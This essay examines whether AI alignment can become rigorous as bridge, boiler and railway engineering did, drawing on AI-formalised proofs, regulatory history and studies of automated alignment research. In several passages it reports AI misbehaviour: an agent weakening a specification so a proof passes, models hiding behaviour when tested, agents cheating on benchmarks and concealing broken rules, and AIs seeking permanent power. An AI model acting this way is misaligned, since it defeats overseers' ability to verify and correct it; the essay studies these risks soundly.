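When Ammann replied to the critics, the best evidence that AI would help was that AI scores on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems with computer-checked answers, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. AI agents have since gone much further. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company's model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, mostly without human help. It contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

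*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents produced a second computer-checked proof of the theorem in November. This took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is about a ninth of the time September's team took, but that team had only dozens of agents, so the second proof may not have been cheaper.

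The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, is a much larger proof. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 715 papers and books among the project's statistics.

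Fifteen people had earlier taken six years to formalise just one of the theorems in the classification, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). The article, published on 3 September, reports that a Chinese team's AI system had formalised that theorem and three others in about seven months. A member of the team said that formalising the full classification was still a very long way off, but less than eight weeks later Axiom announced that it had done so.

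Neither company's announcement gives a total cost. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from its November model. If each line averages ten tokens, writing out the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof once would cost about $5,200. The actual cost must have been much higher, because agents also read a great deal and discard failed attempts. Even many times $5,200 would be small compared with the salaries of 15 people for six years.

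Formalising a proof can also expose errors in the original. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed correction or a different approach. Similarly, RATP found bugs in software that suppliers had already checked.

If agents can do the same for engineering software, companies will have less reason to avoid formal proof. Agents could guide the kind of proofs that needed human help on line 14, and redo them whenever the software changed. Dalrymple also expects proof checkers to be useful for training AI, because a model can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases in it, but a proof has to cover every case.

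But these results are evidence only about the verifier, and guaranteed safe AI also needs a specification and a world model. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, mathematicians agree on what it means, and it needs no world model. For a water company's software, somebody has to write the specification, and as proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in that specification and its assumptions. If an agent writes both the program and the specification, it could make the proof easier by raising the tank's upper limit from 900 centimetres to 9,000. The checker would accept the proof, and the tank would overflow. A person can skip millions of lines of proof but still has to read the statement being proved. Ammann's programme is funding tools that help reviewers do this, for example by showing them surprising behaviour that a specification allows.

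Dickson expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with world models, and the results so far fit that prediction. The agents that formalised the classification could draw on a huge published argument and use a computer to check each step immediately. An agent that models a town's demand for water has to compare its model with the town's records, and using more agents does not make those records accumulate faster.

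## Arguments from engineering history to AI alignment

Proofs that took less work to produce would give alignment researchers a tool that boiler inspectors lacked, but would leave open whether the whole field can become rigorous. Optimists point out that other fields became rigorous. Pessimists reply that those fields took decades and learned from disasters they survived. Others use history to argue that it is too early to write rules for AI.

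### Precedent

The optimistic argument goes like this:

1. Bridge design, railway signalling and aircraft software all began with trial and error.
2. All three later acquired predictive calculation, binding standards or proof.
3. AI alignment today resembles those fields in their early days.

So alignment can become rigorous too.

Arguments from engineering history are biased towards success, since people choose fields as examples because they succeeded. Suppose people tried to make twenty crafts rigorous and managed it with four. Anyone who studied only those four would find a success rate of 100 per cent instead of 20. The real rate is unknown because nobody has a list of all the attempts.

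*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares alignment today to alchemy. Alchemists in the year 1100 had many plans for turning lead into gold, but none could have worked. Scientists can now do it with tiny amounts of lead, but only because they understand atomic physics, which the alchemists would not have discovered by improving their recipes.

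A few successes in other fields are enough to show that a craft doesn't have to stay one, so an optimist may still conclude that alignment *can* become rigorous. But that is compatible with a 1 per cent chance of success. To argue that alignment probably will become rigorous, an optimist has to show that it meets the five preconditions that helped the other fields, and at present it doesn't fully meet any of them.

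Selection also weakens the evidence for those preconditions, though less severely, because the histories of successful fields include failures. The steamboat law of 1838, for example, changed nothing on the same rivers where the law of 1852 worked, and comparing the two provides some evidence about what makes a law effective. A better test would be to look for crafts that met all the preconditions but never became rigorous.

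Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, asks when this kind of comparison is informative. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. Critics often say that the two technologies are too different to compare. Hatz answers that most uses of the comparison don't depend on close similarity, and that only copying a policy or institution does. Her categories also fit the engineering cases:

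| Use of the comparison | Nuclear example | Engineering example | Needs close similarity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying concepts | Deterrence theory, which one proposal adapts to rival AI projects | Range of validity | No |
| Warning of what fails | The Baruch Plan for international control, which the Soviet Union saw as protecting American dominance | Inspection without criteria | No |
| Widening the options | Plans in the 1940s to put all dangerous nuclear work under one international body | A buyer that refuses software without a proof | No |
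| Copying an institution | An AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Aviation-style approval of AI models | Yes |

The argument from precedent belongs in the last row because it predicts that alignment will develop as bridge engineering did. It therefore depends heavily on the claim that alignment resembles those fields in their early days, which has the least support.

Hatz's review also has a selection problem, because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample favours authors who had found the comparison useful. She reports that some of those authors acknowledge that there is only one nuclear history and that nobody can rerun it to see what else would have happened. Engineering offers more cases, but they aren't fully independent. The same British Parliament dealt with bridges, signals and boilers, and William Fairbairn worked on both girders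 and boilers.

### No second attempt

The pessimistic argument starts from the same history:

1. Engineering fields matured largely by learning from failures.
2. They could do so because people survived the failures and tried again.
3. A failure of AI much more capable than people might leave nobody able to try again.

So alignment cannot mature in the usual way, at least for the failures that matter most.

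The book's supplement illustrates this with the *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted sensors to monitor the hull. In January 2018 the director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told senior managers that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. The company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. OceanGate made several more dives before the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

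The *Titan* submersible's sensors were little use without a theory of which readings meant danger. Alignment researchers have no such theory either. In laboratory experiments, for example, people can sometimes induce AI systems to try to kill their operators, but nobody can tell how much of this behavior is role-play and how much is planning. Experts could examine the wreckage after the *Titan* imploded and work out what had gone wrong, but nobody would be left to investigate if advanced AI killed everyone.

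The *Titan* is an imperfect example because OceanGate seems to have needed an inspector with the power to stop it diving at least as much as it needed a better theory. Lochridge understood the danger and refused to authorise crewed tests until somebody had scanned the hull for flaws. Two months later, outside experts also wrote to warn the company. The supplement accepts that experts could guess the problem in advance, and argues that AI developers are worse off because their field is much less mature.

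The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on reading warning signs. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he argues that developers can safely test an AI only where it can't do much harm. He expects that AIs will eventually spread around the world on their own, invent new technologies, and have a chance to make their power permanent. Those conditions would differ from every earlier test, and the AIs would have to behave well with "no do-overs".

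Byrnes thinks engineers can sometimes get a system right without first testing it in the conditions it will face. His former colleagues could not test their solar probe's sensor package in the Sun's outer atmosphere before launch, but it worked the first time because they understood it well enough to predict how it would behave there. He thinks alignment researchers need a similar understanding of AI and are nowhere near it.

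The strongest objection is that AI improves gradually, so each model is a fairly safe test of the next one, and developers will learn from small failures how to prevent large ones. Engineers learned this way from cable-stayed bridges, whose cables shook long before any bridge was in danger of falling. One commenter on Byrnes's post notes that today's language models seem fairly easy to align by writing specifications for them.

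Byrnes replies by comparing this to the fear that a nuclear bomb will set fire to the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on doesn't help, because the first test with a different result kills everybody.

This is right if testers record only whether the atmosphere caught fire, but they could also measure how close it came. In the hypothetical bridges, a neglected effect used up 1 per cent of the safety margin at 100 metres and 16 per cent at 200. Checking only that both bridges were standing would not reveal the effect, but an engineer who measured it could work out that it grew with the fourth power of the length and would use up the whole margin at about 316 metres.

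So small steps can teach people about a large danger if somebody can measure the dangerous tendency and it keeps growing in the same way. AI may not meet either condition. A bridge behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a model that recognises a test may hide what it would otherwise do. The tendency could also start to grow differently if companies change the technology. The commenter who finds today's models fairly easy to align expects that advanced AIs will soon design more efficient successors, which might not reason in words that people can read.

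Gradual progress is therefore a good reason to expect developers to learn from ordinary failures, such as fraud or deleted files, but a much weaker reason to expect them to learn in time about failures that only a far more capable AI could cause. Even if the pessimistic argument is right, alignment could still become rigorous. The engineers on the Paris railway system SACEM found dangerous faults by proof before anyone was hurt. But alignment may have to manage without learning from failures, the method that bridge and boiler engineers relied on most.

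Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that early nuclear reactors had inherent weaknesses, which engineers kept in check with added safety devices. After Chernobyl in 1986, engineers put much more research into reactors that were safe by design. Aydin and colleagues urge AI developers not to wait for their own "Chernobyl moment" and to build values into a model from the start of its training. The nuclear history supports their advice not to wait, but it isn't evidence that their training method would work, and they report no experiment that tests it.

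### The events of 2026 as a trigger

A smaller AI disaster might still push governments to act. In 2026, AI companies faced security incidents, lawsuits and bills in the US Congress. These events will count as a trigger only if a standard or method follows.

They could easily fade, like the ban on high-pressure engines proposed after the *Aetna* explosion. Lawmakers passed a law within eleven weeks of the Armagh railway collision, but they only had to make the leading railways' existing practice compulsory.

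AI has no equally complete set of remedies for a law to require. If Congress had to act within weeks of a disaster, it might pass something like the steamboat law of 1838. The law could require inspections, but inspectors would have few agreed criteria for passing or failing a model.

Lawsuits may work better against AI companies than they did against steamboat owners. Few steamboat victims sued under the 1838 law, partly because boat owners had so little money. The largest AI companies have far more to lose. But courts mostly act after somebody has been harmed, so lawsuits are least useful against a disaster that nobody survives.

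A measurement could also trigger action before anyone is hurt. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes reactions to the evaluator METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold set in its own safety policy, and Mowshowitz backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. But Anthropic wrote the threshold and can change it, so crossing it doesn't have the force of failing a boiler test.

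So far, the events of 2026 seem to have created pressure for change without triggering it. American developers can still release a frontier model without an outside inspector's approval.

### Premature rules

Some people would prefer lawmakers to hold back. The case against early standards is:

1. Rules written while a field is immature turn its current mistakes into requirements.
2. Good designers then stop trying to improve on the rules, and bad ones hide behind them.
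3. AI alignment is immature and changing quickly.

So governments should not impose alignment standards yet.

Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the first two claims about iron bridges in the 1840s, and they are at least as plausible for AI. Most developers first train a model to be capable and then train it to behave well. Aydin and colleagues compare this to "putting lipstick on a pig", because attackers can easily undo the later training. If Aydin and colleagues are right, a law requiring developers to train models in that order would force them to make a basic mistake.

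But the records of bridges, boilers and railways show that different kinds of rule had very different effects:

| Kind of rule | Historical example | What happened | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a material or method | Limits on steel in British structures until 1877 | Delayed the switch to a better material | Require one way of training a model |
| Set a number without explaining it | 5 tons per square inch for wrought-iron bridges | Easy to misuse | Require a pass mark on one public benchmark |
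| Test the finished product | Yearly pressure tests for steamboat boilers from 1852 | Explosions fell | Require several evaluations, some of them secret |
| Require reports | Railway returns on signalling from 1873 | Showed which companies were behind but didn't make them catch up | Publish serious incidents |
| Require permission | Inspection of new railway lines | New lines had safeguards that old ones lacked | Require approval before release |

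Brunel's objection is strong against the first two kinds of rule and much weaker against the others. Steamboat inspectors could test a boiler before anyone had a complete theory of boilers, and the test left boilermakers free to try better designs. The lack of rules also did harm on British railways as late as 1891, when a cast-iron girder broke at Norwood Junction.

The weak point of this reply is that a developer may be able to train a model to pass a test without making it safer in general. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence of this. In its experiments, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce bad behaviour in other models. The improvements carried over to other tests when the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, but not when they tried to improve the score on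 a single benchmark.

A regulator could therefore use several tests, keep some secret and replace them often. The locked safety valves required by the 1852 steamboat law served a similar purpose. A regulator would still learn little, even from good tests, about situations unlike those tested, just as a pressure test missed cracks that were still growing.

Some rules need less theory than others. One proposal that Hatz reviewed would have AI developers decide in advance which events they must report as incidents. They could do that now. Another would have them show that certain risks stay below fixed limits, as nuclear operators do. Nobody can yet measure the risk of most alignment failures well enough to do this, so developers would probably have to guess if a law demanded a number.

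### Time

Even with sensible rules, alignment might become rigorous too late:

1. Earlier fields took decades to become rigorous.
2. AI may become dangerous within a few years.
3. Alignment researchers can't work much faster than engineers in those fields did.

So the rigour will arrive after it is needed.

#### How much work steam safety took

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, tries to put numbers on this comparison. It starts from a scale drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic, on which alignment might be as hard as the steam engine, the Apollo programme or the famous unsolved mathematical problem P versus NP. The author asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to research how much work it took to make steam engines reasonably safe. The model counted only people whose main job was safety:

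| Period | Work | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | Early inventors' work on safety | 100–300 |
| 1820–1880 | Thermodynamics | 500–1,200 |
| 1850–1900 | Research, testing and codes | 2,000–8,000 |
| 1855–1900 | Boiler inspection | 10,000–20,000 |

The post gives the total as 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about 200 years, but the rows add up to 12,600 to 29,500. The model's figure for inspectors is also doubtful, because it is based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years if there had been that many throughout. The end date of 1900 is early, since the Brockton explosion and the American engineers' boiler code came later. The estimate may have the right order of magnitude, but it can't support a precise comparison.

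By this estimate, working out how to make boilers safe took between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years, at least two-thirds of which went into inspecting individual boilers.

The author combined several estimates by Claude and ChatGPT of the work done on alignment since 2001 and got a range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. ChatGPT's figures were often higher, and the author could not find a clear reason. If the lowest figure is right, alignment has had about as much work as steam safety had by 1870.

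The author guesses that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done. If 10,000 person-years have achieved that much, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000. That is several times the estimate for steam but far less than the model's estimate of roughly 3.5 million person-years for rocketry up to the end of Apollo. The author still doubts that the work will be finished in time, and wants the field to more than double its rate of growth.

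Person-years are also a poor guide to how long a job takes. Fairbairn could not have sped up his test of a wrought-iron girder by hiring more staff, because the water wheel had to lift and lower the weight hundreds of thousands of times. But much of the delay in the older fields had nothing to do with research. British railways knew about interlocking for some thirty years before Parliament made all of them use it. By contrast, RATP was demanding proved software about six years after SACEM opened. If rigour took decades, that was partly because governments and companies put off paying for it.

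#### How fast AI is changing

Six years may also be too long. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the length would double ten times during the three years it took to write a standard, so models could handle tasks about a thousand times as long by the time the standard came into force.

The pace of AI progress may be increasing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included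 models from other companies.

People disagree about how fast AI will progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously did. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later, though it has not prevented a doubling so far. Naam argues that the usual forecasts exaggerate. From June to October 2026, the length of the tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted.

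If Naam is right, alignment researchers have more time than the benchmarks suggest, but even the lower estimates leave them much less time than boiler inspectors had.

#### Automated alignment research

The best reply to the argument about time is that AI could speed up alignment research too. Two studies from August 2026 suggest how far this might work.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, and get a score. It could then build on whatever had worked for the others. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models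 up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training. At that rate, five agents could work for 48 hours for $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in eight hours.

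Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably contributed to it. Still, the result is strong evidence that agents can do this kind of work quickly and cheaply. New agents that were given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

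The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested judgement using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and scored them again, and the team kept only pairs on which people felt confident. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. With only 92 pairs, luck could move a score by about ten points either way, so the model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

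A test that scores agreement with experts would mark down a model whose judgement was better than theirs. But *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness by a different method. AI agents read the literature of four areas of computing research up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers people published in 2026. Experts who did not know which ideas were the AI's thought the AI proposals less likely to succeed. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so they probably weren't brilliant ideas that people had missed.

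These results are consistent, because an agent with poor judgement can still find a good training method if it can make 150 attempts and a benchmark scores each one. It has no such scores to guide it when it must choose which problem matters, or decide whether a safety technique will keep working on a much more capable model. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the second question as an example of one that is hard to turn into a score. Byrnes thinks developers have to answer that same question correctly the first time.

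Suppose making alignment rigorous would take people twenty years, half of it on work that a benchmark can score and half on work that needs judgement. If AI agents did the first half ten times as fast, the job would still take eleven years, or ten if they did it instantly. To save more time than that, AI would have to help with the judgement as well.

People would then have to decide how far to trust it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or concealed that they had broken a rule. The team could catch the cheating because it had clear rules and could inspect the agents' code. An agent that recommended a bad research plan might break no rule, and people might not discover that the plan was bad until they had followed it.
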